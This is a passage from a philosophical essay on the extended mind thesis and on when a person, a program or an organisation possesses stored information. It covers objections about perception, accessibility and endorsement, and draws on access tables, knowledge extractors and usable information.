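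The conditions also concern belief, not knowledge. Twin Otto's entry can meet all four, but he doesn't know that the museum is on 51st Street, because it isn't. Otto might also have written down an address with no better reason than William had for expecting tails. If the address turned out to be right, he would have a true belief by luck. Clark sometimes overlooks this difference. His *Memento's Revenge* takes its title from a film about Leonard, a man who can't form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. Another character shouts at him, "YOU don't know anything." Clark answers that Leonard's notes and tattoos could add to his "long-term knowledge and dispositional belief". The Otto argument supports the claim about belief, but Leonard would have knowledge only if his beliefs were also true and he had reached them in an appropriate way.

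### Does Otto believe only that the address is in the notebook?

According to Clark, the most common response to Otto's story is that before Otto opens the notebook, he believes only that the address is in it. On this view, that belief leads him to look, and he forms a belief about the street only after looking. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step".

Clark replies by asking why we don't describe Inga in the same way. We could claim that at first she believed only that her memory contained the address, and that she formed a belief about the street when her memory supplied it. This sounds wrong, because Inga normally uses her memory without thinking about it. Clark supposes that Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it the same way. If so, the additional belief about where the address is stored is as unnecessary for him as it is for Inga.

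The reply works well for Otto's walk but less well for what he does just before it. Chalmers asks in his foreword why Otto reached for his notebook. The natural answer is that he wanted to get to the museum, didn't know where it was and believed that the notebook contained the address. Nothing Inga does needs a similar explanation. A simpler explanation is better only if it explains as much, and without Otto's belief about the notebook, it is harder to explain why he reached for it.

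Chalmers concludes that the right description depends on what we want to explain. If we ask why Otto walked north, we can say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street and treat the notebook as part of the background. If we ask why he opened the notebook, we naturally say that he didn't yet know the address. Chalmers compares this to a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to switch between facing one way and the other. We give similar pairs of explanations when no notebook is involved. Suppose a child has to think before answering that 7 times 8 is 56, but gets every question right. We can explain her hesitation by saying that she didn't know the answer, and her correct answers by saying that she knew her multiplication table.

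This may mean that "Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street" is true in some conversations and false in others. Chalmers also mentions that the sentence might always be true, in which case "he didn't know the address" is useful but strictly false. Or it might always be false, or the word "belief" might be too indefinite to settle the matter. He regards these as questions about words. For him, the important claim is that Otto's entry and Inga's memory explain behavior in much the same way.

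The two-step account also has a weakness that Clark doesn't mention. Believing that the address is in the notebook doesn't rule out having a belief about the address itself. Before an exam, a student may believe that she will remember the date of a battle if she thinks for a moment, and nobody would infer that she has no belief about the date. To show that Otto has no belief about the address, a critic needs a further reason to treat his notebook differently from the student's memory.

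### Gertler's objection

Another response treats Inga and Otto alike but denies that the standing belief is part of either person's mind. Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, agrees that Otto's notebook plays the same role as a stored memory, but thinks that counting the notebook as part of his mind has unacceptable consequences. Gertler blames the assumption that stored memories are mental states. On this view, only occurrent states, such as sensations and the thoughts a person is having now, are mental in the strict sense. Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, also concludes that the mind is much narrower than people ordinarily believe.

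The appeal to simplicity doesn't help against this position, because Gertler leaves stored states out of the explanation for both people. Otto walks to 53rd Street because he now thinks the museum is there, and the notebook affects his walk only by causing that thought. If Twin Otto misread his own "51st" as "53rd", he would walk the same way as Otto.

That is correct, but it doesn't make the entry irrelevant. A cause that works through another cause can still explain the result, sometimes better than the direct cause does. If Otto visits the museum every month and forgets each visit before the next, he has a new thought each time. The entry explains why he always thinks of the same street.

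Gertler's other objections concern who owns a mind. In one story, an evil demon puts beliefs into the head of a woman called Elsa. The demon never sleeps, and Elsa receives the beliefs easily and can't help accepting them. She gave the demon permission long ago, when she mistook it for a virtuous creature. Gertler argues that the demon therefore meets all four conditions and would be part of Elsa's mind, although she would naturally think of it as outside herself.

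However, the example may not meet the conditions. Otto's notebook contains an address before he needs it, and he consults it when the address is relevant. Elsa doesn't consult anything, because the demon decides what she will think and when, and there doesn't have to be any settled information for her to draw on. Her general permission is also much weaker than past endorsement, which requires her to have accepted the particular belief herself.

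The case is more troubling if Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The brothers share one notebook and trust each other's entries as much as their own. If its contents are Otto's beliefs, they are Ingo's too, and the two minds overlap. Gertler objects that people normally have a way of finding out what they believe that nobody else can use. Otto and Ingo would both find out by reading the same page. Schwengerer, in *Extending Introspection*, also thinks it is not obvious that Otto is introspecting when he looks in his notebook to learn what he believes.

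Clark denies that exclusive access is essential to a memory. If scientists found a way for someone else to look into his memories occasionally, he argues, the memories would still be his. This is persuasive about memories, but Gertler's objection still has some force for beliefs. Most people would find it strange to say that Otto and Ingo share a single belief, rather than each having a belief with the same content.

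Gertler's own view reduces the self to whatever is going through a person's mind at the moment and threatens the continuity of their mental life, as Clark and Chalmers pointed out in their original paper. Gertler replies that cars can form a unified group because one factory made them all, although the factory isn't a car. Similarly, a person's thoughts could belong together because they come from the same lasting organism, even if that organism's stored information isn't part of the mind.

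Coleman defends the possibility of such a view by reversing the parity principle. Under the reversed principle, a process in the head isn't mental if we would refuse to count it as mental outside the head. People don't ordinarily count an entry in a book as mental, so Inga's stored memory isn't mental either. Location inside or outside the skull makes no difference under either principle, yet they give opposite results, and Coleman concludes that Clark and Chalmers assume what they need to prove when they choose theirs. They do have to assume that Inga had her belief before she recalled it, but almost everyone accepts this before hearing about Otto. People say that Inga knows where the museum is even while she is thinking about lunch, and it is hard to describe ordinary life without assuming that people have such beliefs.

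Gertler's objection applies equally to Inga's memory and Otto's notebook. To know whether a machine possesses information the way Inga does when she isn't thinking about it, we still have to describe that way of possessing information, even if we decide not to call it mental.

### Perception and Chalmers's restatement

Otto has to look at his notebook, while Inga "has to look at nothing", as Keith Butler put it in an objection that Clark quotes. Clark and Chalmers replied that describing Otto's looking as perception assumes that the notebook is outside his mind. If Otto and the notebook form one system, the information moves within that system, as it does when Inga remembers. They also pointed to the robot in the *Terminator* films, which retrieves its memories as text displayed in its field of vision. This unusual display hardly shows that the robot had no memories before the text appeared.

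Critics then looked for a feature of perception that would distinguish Otto's case from Inga's without assuming the answer. Martin Davies observed that Otto could misread his notebook. Clark replied that Inga could also misrecall something her memory had stored correctly. Ron Chrisley suggested that children do not start out encountering their own memory as an object, whereas Otto once encountered notebooks that way. Clark replied that an infant may first encounter its own hand as an object, yet the hand is still part of the infant.

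Kim Sterelny objects that the world outside the body contains other agents who may gain from deceiving us, so we have to check what we perceive in ways that we don't check our memories. Clark accepts the point but says that people often don't check. In experiments on change blindness, viewers fail to notice large changes to a scene while they are attending to something else. Clark argues that they miss the changes because they rely on the scene to stay the same, much as they rely on memory. Otto trusts his notebook in the same way. If he began to suspect that someone was altering it and started double-checking the entries, Clark would no longer count it as part of his mind.

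So perception can sometimes play the role of memory. But Otto still sees the notebook, reaches for it and writes in it, and Chalmers concedes in his foreword that the original reply was "too quick". Perception and action might therefore mark a principled boundary, with only what happens between them counting as mind. Jerry Fodor appeals to a similar everyday picture in *Where is my mind*, his London Review of Books review of Clark's book, in which the mind and the world are distinct and interact through perception and action. Chalmers recalls that Philip Pettit raised a version of this objection in Florence in August 1995, after Chalmers's first talk on the subject. Chalmers now considers it by far the strongest objection.

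Chalmers later restated the thesis because its original form was too easy to accept. As he summarizes it in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, the original thesis was roughly that things outside a person can partly constitute that person's mental states when they play the right role in driving cognitive processes. Clark had described a woman, Diva, who loses the ability to do simple division after minor brain damage and regains it when an external silicon circuit takes over the task. Even the most persistent opponents of the extended mind agree that the circuit could be part of her thinking. In *Two Versions of the Extended Mind Thesis*, Farkas (2012) argued that a thesis merely about where the mind's physical basis lies is comparatively trivial, and that the interesting question is about the nature of standing states.

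Chalmers agreed that the original formulation was too weak but didn't want to limit the thesis to standing states, since that would exclude the Tetris player. He also rejected versions that depend on the technology of the day. Ned Block likes to say that the thesis was false when Clark and Chalmers wrote the paper in 1995 and that smartphones have since made it true. On Chalmers's new formulation, external things can partly constitute a person's mental states *in virtue of the person's sensorimotor interaction with them*, that is, interaction through the senses and bodily movement. This covers Otto and the Tetris player but not Diva, whose circuit exchanges signals directly with her brain.

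The restated thesis can't avoid the objection from perception, because it is false if the mind ends where perception and action begin. Chalmers doesn't think the objection is decisive. He would reject that boundary, even if it meant revising common sense, because Otto's entry explains so much of what an ordinary belief explains. But he has never regarded the matter as settled. According to a footnote in the original paper, Clark and Chalmers are listed in order of their degree of belief in the thesis, with Clark first. Ten years later, Chalmers wrote that he was, if anything, more confident, but still did not think the case was "completely cut and dried".

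A computer reading its own memory is more like Diva than Otto in that signals pass directly from the memory to the processor, and nothing has to look at a page. The strongest objection to Otto's belief therefore doesn't apply to it. But the computer is harder to compare with Inga. Chalmers thinks a standing belief plausibly has to be available to consciousness, and through consciousness to the control of action. Otto and Inga are both conscious, so comparing them doesn't test this requirement. If it is essential to belief, a search program without consciousness has no standing beliefs, however reliably it finds the museum's address. *Memento's Revenge* gives a coarser account, on which it is enough that the information is typically trusted and guides reasoning, choice and behavior in roughly the usual ways. An unconscious machine could in principle meet that standard, but not merely by returning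 the matching line from a directory.

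## Accessibility and ease of retrieval

Clark and Chalmers invented Lucy to answer an objection about speed. Inga's memory seems to have a fast connection to the part of her mind that makes decisions, whereas Otto has to turn pages. Lucy, who goes to museums with Inga, has a memory with only a slow connection, because of unusual biology or some past misfortune. She takes longer than Inga to recall the address, but Clark and Chalmers think she clearly believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Slowness alone therefore doesn't disqualify Otto. They would be more reluctant to credit Lucy with the belief if she had to struggle to remember and often failed, or if she could remember only with a psychotherapist's help.

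These harder cases involve more than speed. Suppose Lucy always remembers the address after ten minutes. She can still plan a visit, but she can't direct a driver waiting at a red light. If she remembers it at once on some days and not at all on others, her memory is unreliable. If she needs the psychotherapist's help, the address is still in her head, but retrieving it depends partly on another person's skill. Clark and Chalmers can't object to outside help as such, because Otto depends on his notebook. The important difference seems to be that Otto always has his notebook with him, while Lucy sees the therapist by appointment.

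A machine can hold information that is far harder to reach than Lucy's. Suppose a program stores a number, N, that someone produced by multiplying two 300-digit prime numbers (numbers divisible only by themselves and 1). Only one pair of primes has N as its product, so anyone with unlimited time could work out the primes from N. In that sense the program contains the information needed to identify them, but it can't output them. Finding them by dividing N by 2, 3, 4 and so on could take up to 10³⁰⁰ divisions. At a billion billion divisions a second, that would take 10²⁸² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

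Mathematicians have much better methods, but these are still too slow for very large numbers. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit product of two primes, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core, and a 600-digit product is vastly harder to factor. Multiplying the two primes takes far less than a millisecond. The steps are easier to follow with small numbers. If the primes are 7 and 11, N is 77.

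### Explicit and implicit information

David Kirsh proposed in 1990 that information is explicit in a system to the degree that the system can extract it easily. A reader gets the number 5 immediately from the numeral "5", but has to do some arithmetic to get it from "the fifth root of 3,125". Most people take longer still with "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125", but someone who had memorized the powers of 5 would find it easy, so the number would be more explicit for them. In Kirsh's strictest formulation, information is explicit only if the system can extract it in constant time, meaning a time that doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

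On this account, the factors are explicit in "7 × 11" and less so in "77", although both expressions stand for the same number. "77", however, makes it easier to see that the number is less than 80. A program that stores the two 300-digit primes can produce N almost immediately, but a program that stores only N can't produce the primes.

Many people think information is explicit if it sits somewhere in the system as a separate item that one could point to. Kirsh called this the structural view and contrasted it with the process view, on which explicitness depends on how the system gets the information out. A sentence in a library without a catalogue is explicit on the structural view, even if it would take years to find. Even after finding a sentence, a reader may not grasp its meaning right away. One of Kirsh's examples is "Police police police police police", which is grammatical but takes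 most readers much longer to understand than to read. It means that police whom other police police themselves police police.

*Explicitness with psychological ground* proposes a middle position that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. It also objects that the earlier accounts had lost touch with psychological research. The process view, though, is more relevant to deciding whether a system possesses information. An identifiable item is of no use to a system that can't find it, and a system can use a fact that has no entry of its own, as when a program works out that 77 is odd.

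Kirsh measures how hard it is for the system itself to retrieve the information. If an outsider can factor N with a better computer, that doesn't make the factors any more explicit for the program. This fits Lucy's case too, since a therapist's skill doesn't count as hers. But Kirsh gives only a scale of difficulty, from the numeral "5" to the factors of N, and doesn't say where on it possession ends.

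### Access depends on the question

A single position on that scale may not be enough to describe a system's access to a fact. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, recall that computer hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books, which list entries by number instead of by name. A hacker who wanted to trick the person at a certain number could look up their name and use it to gain their confidence. The ordinary phone book contained the same listings, but he would have had to read hundreds of pages to find the right one. Similarly, someone with a printed directory can quickly find the address of the Museum of Modern Art, but would take much longer to find out what is at 11 West 53rd Street.

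People's memories have the same limitation. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with the name, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If we say simply that Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we will wrongly expect him to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we will wrongly expect him to answer neither.

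Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an access table. Each row gives a situation that calls for information, which they call an elicitation condition, and the information that the person can immediately use in that situation. The program that stores N would have a table like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information available to the program |
|---|---|
| Someone asks whether N is odd | N is odd |
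| Someone offers one of the two primes and asks whether it divides N | It divides N |
| Someone asks for the factors of N | Nothing relevant |

The program can recognize the factors but can't recall them. When given one of the primes, it divides N by that number, finds no remainder and outputs yes. This resembles Jack's trouble with his neighbor's name, but Jack once learned the name, while the program never had the factors in any other form.

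Access can also depend on the task the information is needed for. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition, who couldn't say how a slot was tilted or turn a card to match it. When asked to put the card into the slot, she turned it correctly at once. A chess engine might be similar. Its calculation that the enemy king is exposed guides its next move, but if the engine can only output moves, it can't report that the king is exposed.

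Elga and Rayo's rule of thumb is that we should ascribe a belief to someone when their table predicts enough of the behavior that people ordinarily associate with having it. They reject the simpler rule that someone believes a fact if it appears in any row of their table. Under their rule of thumb, Jack is a borderline case, but the program isn't, because it can use the factors only after someone else has supplied them.

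An access table shows what a system can do with information but not how it does it. Elga and Rayo are deliberately neutral about mechanisms, and they borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh. Customers who want a book quickly don't care whether the shop takes it from a warehouse or prints it when they order. Similarly, a table can include facts that a system works out on demand. This neutrality has the same drawback as Dennett's approach, since a table can't distinguish a program that telephones an operator from one with the address in memory.

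Philosophers also disagree about why access fails. Elga and Rayo develop an approach on which a mind consists of fragments, and different fragments guide it in different situations. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, finds this too crude. He gives the example of a chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two, but who would have recognized each step of the mate if someone had pointed it out. Such players can often combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows of don't explain that. He thinks the general problem is retrieving information in the format that the task requires, which can fail because the conversion is too hard or because the memory is badly indexed. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access.

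The program that stores N supports Schwarz's diagnosis. It stores a single number in one place and isn't divided into fragments, but the number is in the wrong format for the question, and converting it takes too long.

A related proposal treats belief as a relation between a person, a question and an answer, so that Jack could believe something relative to one question and not another. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal grant that this avoids some problems about logical omniscience but argue that it faces other, closely related ones. Their caution seems justified, since explaining why one question is harder than another requires describing the procedures the system uses to find its answers, not just naming the question.

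### What a system's own procedure can compute

Halpern, Moses and Vardi's *Algorithmic Knowledge* makes those procedures part of the definition of knowledge. It gives each agent its own algorithm, rather than leaving a designer to ascribe knowledge from outside. The algorithm takes a sentence and the agent's local data, and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The agent knows what the sentence expresses if the algorithm returns "yes".

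An agent whose algorithm answered "yes" to everything would know everything, so knowledge also requires the algorithm to be sound. A sound algorithm says "yes" only when the sentence is true in every situation that is possible given the agent's information. It can still be useless, since an algorithm that always returns "?" never makes a mistake. The definition no longer implies that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows, because its algorithm might return "yes" for the axioms of arithmetic and "?" for a difficult theorem.

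Here the system itself extracts the information, as a definition of possession requires. Without a time limit, however, the definition is much too broad. If the program that stores N also has a routine for trying every possible divisor, it will eventually answer any question about the factors correctly, even if that takes 10²⁸² seconds. The logician Ho Ngoc Duc later introduced a separate notion of knowledge for each time limit, so that an agent knows something within n units of time if it can reliably reach the answer "yes" in that time. With a limit of a few seconds, the program wouldn't know whether the last digit of N's smaller prime factor is 7.

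A time limit doesn't solve the whole problem, because testing knowledge with complete sentences puts the answer in the question. The program can immediately check the sentence "7 and 11 are prime and their product is 77." It can also check the same kind of sentence about the 300-digit primes and output "yes" within seconds, because testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring. By the definition, the program then already knows which two primes produced N, although it couldn't have named them.

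We could deal with this by also testing the algorithm with open questions, such as "Which primes produced N?" The program would fail, as Jack fails when someone asks who lives in 23-H. That brings the algorithmic definition closer to Elga and Rayo's tables. It also shows that being able to check an answer quickly is a poor sign of possessing it, since a combination lock can check a combination instantly but can't supply the right one.

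### Extraction from outside

Cryptographers needed a definition of what it is for a machine to know a secret, because they wanted machines to prove that they know one without revealing it. On their definition, a machine knows a secret if there is an efficient procedure, called a knowledge extractor, that can obtain the secret by running the machine. Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich gave an influential version in 1992. Let a be the machine's chance of passing a test for the secret and k the chance that the test allows for bluffing. Whenever a is greater than k, the extractor must obtain the secret in an average number of steps no greater than

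C / (a − k),

where C grows only moderately (as a fixed power) with the length of the numbers involved. The better the machine is at passing the test, the faster the extractor must succeed.

A calculation due to Michael Rabin shows how an extractor can use a machine's answers to factor a number N. Suppose a machine can find square roots modulo 77, meaning that it works only with remainders after division by 77. The extractor picks a number, say 10, squares it to get 100, and subtracts 77 to get 23. It then asks the machine for a square root of 23. The correct answers are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the machine returns 10 or 67, the answer doesn't help, and the extractor tries again with another number. If the machine returns 45, the extractor subtracts 10 to get 35 and computes the largest number that divides both 35 and 77, which is 7, a factor of 77.

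The machine receives only the 23, so its answer can't depend on which root the extractor started from, and each try succeeds about half the time. The same method works on the 600-digit N, and the extractor's own computation takes a fraction of a second. A machine that can reliably find square roots modulo N therefore knows the factors in the cryptographers' sense, even if none of its commands displays them. The program that only stores N almost certainly doesn't, because an extractor that could get the factors by running it would in effect be a fast method of factoring.

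This definition lets an outsider do the extracting, but it requires more than carrying information, since the extractor depends on what the machine can do. An engineer could copy a go-kart's recording even if the kart had no use for it, whereas Rabin's method relies on the machine solving problems as hard as factoring. The machine uses the factors, or something equivalent to them, but can't report them, like a patient who can post a card through a slot but can't report the slot's angle.

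Extractors can also return a machine to an earlier state, which no ordinary questioner can do. In a scheme published by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir in 1986, a machine proves that it knows a secret number, s, that is a square root of a public number modulo N. In each round the machine picks a random number, r, and announces its square. The questioner then asks for either r or r × s. Neither answer alone reveals s, because r is random. A machine that doesn't know s can prepare for one of the two requests but not both, so it has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round and less than a one in a million chance of passing twenty. The extractor saves the machine's state after it has announced the square, asks for r, restores the saved state and asks for r × s. Dividing the second answer by the first gives s.

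The test suits programs better than people, because nobody can restore Lucy to the state she was in a minute ago. It is also informative only about secrets that are hard to find. An extractor can factor 77 without any help, so by this definition any object knows that 77 is 7 times 11. That doesn't matter to cryptographers, who are interested in secrets that outsiders can't work out. But most of what people call knowledge, such as a museum's address, isn't secret, and an extractor that already had the address could "extract" it from anything.

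Yilun Xu, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues provided a measure in 2020 that applies to ordinary facts. Their *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* modifies mutual information by limiting the methods that an observer may use. Each permitted method looks at X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. The usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty of the best permitted predictor:

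usable information = uncertainty about Y without X − uncertainty about Y given X.

Uncertainty here means the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best permitted method assigns to the true value. If the observer may use any method, the reduction in uncertainty from seeing the data is ordinary mutual information.

Every prime greater than 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. If the smaller of the two secret primes is equally likely to leave either remainder, N has 1 bit of mutual information with the answer, because N determines which it is. Suppose we allow only methods that an ordinary computer can finish in an hour. If none of them does better than guessing, which seems likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit both before and after seeing N, so the usable information is zero. If someone discovered a quick method that justified 90 percent confidence in each answer,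 the uncertainty after seeing N would fall to 0.469 bits and the usable information would be 0.531 bits, as with the garden sensor.

Usable information also better explains learning by calculation. If someone writes the smaller prime next to N, the mutual information with the remainder stays at 1 bit, but the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The compact model in Flint's example may also contain more usable information than the recordings it replaced, because a system with limited time can extract more from it.

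Whether the measure describes possession depends on whose methods it permits. If a researcher chooses the methods, a high score may show only that the researcher found a good way to decode the system's states. The same concern applies to experiments on what language models store and can recall. To find out what the system itself can use, we have to permit only methods that the rest of the system could carry out with its actual connections and in the time it has. For example, a chip that decrypts a directory doesn't help a navigation system that isn't connected to the chip.

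### A score for organizations

Companies also store more than anyone in them can easily find. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure a company's knowledge of a fact by how quickly and reliably it could establish it. Perrier develops the metric for legal questions about what a company knew, but it can also serve as a general account of graded possession. For any procedure that the company could use,

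score = 1 / (1 + expected time / reference time) × (1 − total error).

The reference time depends on the context. A procedure that takes no time scores 1 for speed, and one that takes the reference time scores 0.5. Total error combines the chances of failing to find the right documents, compose an answer from them and check it, assuming these failures are independent. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold.

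Suppose a search takes 2 seconds and the reference time is 10 seconds. The speed factor is 1 / (1 + 2/10), or about 0.833. If the three stages fail 5, 4 and 2 percent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 0.894,

so the total error is about 10.6 percent. The score is 0.833 × 0.894, or about 0.74. With a threshold of 0.7 the company knows the fact, and with a threshold of 0.8 it doesn't.

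If the same document is in a paper archive and takes 30 days to find, the search takes 259,200 times the 10-second reference time. With the same error rates, the score is about 0.0000034, and even a perfectly accurate archivist would raise it only to about 0.0000039. But if the company is planning a building that will take years, and the reference time is one year, the speed factor for the same search is about 0.92 and the score about 0.83. The choice of reference time can therefore determine the outcome before any measurements are made.

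The company must be able to extract the information through its staff and machines, but it need not have carried out the search. Perrier's toy simulation shows why the kind of search matters. Two imaginary firms hold the same 62 documents, some of which refer to price fixing with euphemisms such as "market harmony". One firm searches for keywords and is likely to miss these documents. The other uses a search that compares meanings and then passes the results to a language model. Like the owners of an ordinary and a reverse phone book, the firms store the same information but can't use it to answer the same questions.

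However, combining speed and accuracy in one number causes problems. Tossing a coin to answer a yes-or-no question takes almost no time and is wrong half the time, so it scores about 0.5. A perfectly accurate search that takes the full 10 seconds also scores 0.5, so any threshold high enough to exclude the coin also excludes the accurate search. An instant search that is wrong a quarter of the time scores 0.75, slightly more than the 2-second search that is wrong 10.6 percent of the time. There is no principle for deciding how much accuracy a second is worth, and nothing in the idea of knowledge suggests that speed can make up for error.

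Under the error formula, the company in the example could also raise its score by skipping the final check, since its total error would fall from 10.6 to 8.8 percent and it would save time. The formula counts the check only as another possible source of error, even though its purpose is to catch earlier mistakes. Measuring the error of the whole procedure directly would avoid this problem, and Perrier recommends doing so when the errors at different stages aren't independent.

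It is probably better to treat time and error separately. Perrier also describes an "epistemic frontier", the set of all combinations of cost and error that a company can achieve. A company could then count as having access to a fact only if some procedure is fast and accurate enough for the purpose. This rules out the coin but not the careful search. However, someone has to choose two limits instead of one.

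### Where possession ends

Any time limit on retrieval looks arbitrary. If Lucy can take ten seconds to remember the address, it is hard to see why eleven should matter. But Clark and Chalmers accept that belief has borderline cases, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker takes a similar view of accessible information. He sees a continuum with no very natural place to draw a line, but doesn't think this is a serious problem, because what people count as knowledge or belief varies with the situation.

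The degrees in this reply are degrees of access, meaning how many situations the information can guide a person in. They are separate from degrees of confidence. Lucy may be completely certain of the address once she has remembered it, and someone with an excellent memory may immediately recall a rumor that they only half believe. How many situations matter, and how long a person has in each, depends on the context. A contestant in a timed quiz who remembers the answer after the bell didn't know it for the purposes of the quiz, though the same memory would be quick enough for planning a holiday. Similarly, a chess engine may find a winning line only after a minute, which is soon enough in a slow game but too late in a fast one.

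The vagueness doesn't affect every case. Inga has the address on any reasonable standard, and the program that stores N lacks the factors unless the standard allows it at least the age of the universe to find them. Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly. It is sensible to conclude that a system with that computer would possess the factors, though the present program doesn't, because accessibility depends on the store together with the procedures and hardware that can use it.

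A more serious objection is that being able to work something out quickly is not the same as already knowing it. If people implicitly believe whatever they could quickly derive, Inga already knows that 40,312 plus 2 is 40,314, even if she has never thought about either number. Other philosophers would say that she comes to know it when she does the sum. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper have developed a logic that fits this second view. In it, someone who believes that it is raining, and that it rains only if the streets are wet, can come to believe that the streets are wet after a short piece of reasoning.

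Elga and Rayo's argument favors the first answer, at least for memory. Suppose Jack has no belief about Beatrice Ogden's apartment until he hears her name, and then quickly acquires one. Elga and Rayo ask what in his earlier state of mind made the answer come so easily. If nothing did, his memories were not part of that state of mind. If his memories did, we still have to describe his access to them by saying which questions they allow him to answer. For deciding what a system possesses, it may not matter much whether we call the earlier state belief or something else that explains the same behavior.

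Counting easy conclusions as already known need not bring back logical omniscience, because the time needed to reach them adds up. A mathematician who knows the axioms can find every step of a long proof obvious and still not have known the theorem, because working through all the steps takes too long. The same applies to recall. Suppose the limit is five seconds and a contestant needs four seconds to recall each of two dates. She knows each date by this standard, but if she needs more than five seconds to produce both, she doesn't know the pair. That is an odd thing to say in most conversations, though reasonable in a timed quiz.

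Elga and Rayo's puzzle of finding an English word that ends in "mt" shows another way that ease of retrieval can be misleading. Many people are stuck for a while, although they have known how to spell "dreamt" since childhood. If someone had told them that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have said they already knew that. They possessed the information for the purpose of spelling the word, and solving the puzzle made it available for another purpose. A single measurement of how long they took to answer would not show this difference.

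Ease of retrieval can't be sufficient for possession, because some things are easy to find out. Inga can look out of the window and see in a second whether it is raining. She didn't know this before she looked, even if remembering the museum's address takes her longer. Similarly, a program that requests an address from a distant server may get it faster than a program that searches its own disk. To separate having information from acquiring it, we could cut off new input and see whether the system can still answer. Inga would still know the address with her eyes shut, and the program that stores 7 and 11 could still work out 77, but the program that relies on the server would fail.

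Otto would also fail this test unless we count the notebook as part of him, which is the point in dispute. We therefore have to decide where the system ends before we can apply the test, and measuring retrieval times can't settle that. Clark excluded Google because people don't automatically endorse its results, rather than for slowness.

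## Endorsement: accepting what one retrieves

Someone who looks up an address in a guidebook may find it as fast as Inga remembers it, but still wonder whether the guidebook is out of date. Inga normally doesn't question her memory in this way. Two of the four conditions that Clark and Chalmers drew from Otto's case concern this difference. Automatic endorsement is about what a person does with information when they retrieve it, and past endorsement is about how the information came to be stored.

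### What automatic endorsement is for

Smart (2021), in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, suggests that automatic endorsement matters because it ties stored information to behavior. If Otto accepts whatever he reads in his notebook, anyone who has seen the entry "53rd Street" can predict where he will go when he wants to visit the museum. But if he is wary of his own notes, he might read the entry, decide that it is wrong and walk to 52nd Street. The entry would then neither predict nor explain his walk, and we would be wrong to say he believes that the museum is on 53rd.

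The same condition separates a memory from a book that a person merely consults. In a later wording that Smart quotes, Clark says that retrieved information should not usually face critical scrutiny, "unlike the opinions of other people". A tourist who reads in a guidebook that the museum is closed on Tuesdays still has to decide whether to believe it.

It is less clear how much checking the condition allows. Smart explores this with a working app for the Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that adds images to the wearer's view. A gallery visitor, Gustav, looks at a painting and taps the air. The app sends a photo to an online image-recognition service, looks up the resulting keywords in a machine-readable version of Wikipedia, and displays the title, the artist and a copy of the painting. This usually takes four to eight seconds, and the result is sometimes wrong. For Klimt's *The Kiss*, the app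 returned a painting of the same name by Francesco Hayez. Gustav therefore compares the displayed copy with the painting on the wall, and if they don't match, he says he doesn't know.

Gustav doesn't accept everything the app gives him. Smart argues that Gustav's check is harmless because it works as a gate, and compares it to a notebook in which Otto has crossed out some entries, such as "52nd Street", but not others, such as "53rd Street". As long as Otto ignores the crossed-out entries and accepts the rest, we can predict his walk as well as before.

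This seems right for checks whose outcome we can foresee, but some checks replace the stored information as the basis for action. Suppose Otto telephones the museum every time he reads its address and goes wherever the receptionist tells him. His entry now does little more than remind him to call. If the museum had moved, he would go to the new building, whatever his notebook said. It is at best unclear what he believes about the address before he calls, even though he reads the notebook as often as ever.

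### Past endorsement and the altered notebook

Automatic endorsement doesn't exclude information that a person has never seen. Clark and Chalmers ask whether someone believes the contents of the page in front of them before reading it. If the page came from a source the reader trusted completely, they would accept whatever was on it, and the page is easily accessible. Requiring past endorsement excludes the contents, because the reader hasn't accepted them yet. This requirement would also help with Gertler's brothers, who share one notebook, since each would have only the beliefs that he had accepted himself.

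Clark and Chalmers nevertheless doubted that belief requires past endorsement, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Beliefs can also form unnoticed in more ordinary ways. Inga probably knows which of her neighbors owns a dog, but she may never have considered the matter and accepted it. People also come to believe things they once rejected. Someone may dismiss a rumor, forget where it came from, and years later remember it as a fact. If belief required past endorsement, none of these memories would count as beliefs, although they guide what people say and do just as other beliefs do.

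Tampering is the harder case, and Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto believes newly installed information if somebody has altered his notebook. Suppose a prankster changes "53rd" to "51st" while Otto is asleep. In the morning Otto will walk to 51st Street without hesitation, just as Twin Otto does, but Twin Otto made the mistake himself. If belief requires past endorsement, Otto has lost his belief about the museum's location and gained no new one; otherwise, he acquired a false belief overnight.

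The second answer seems less strange when applied to Inga. If a surgeon altered her memory while she slept, so that she woke up sure that the museum was on 51st Street and went there, most people would say that she now believed it. They might add that the belief wasn't really her own, or that nobody should blame her for it, but those questions are separate from whether she believes it. A functionalist who looks only at present causes and effects has to treat the two cases alike. Clark and Chalmers leave room for this view, but also for one in which history matters somewhat, as long as the present matters most.

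### Too many beliefs or too few

Clark warned in 2008 that dropping the condition risks "an unwelcome explosion of potential dispositional beliefs", and Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, argues that Clark's theory can't avoid such an explosion.

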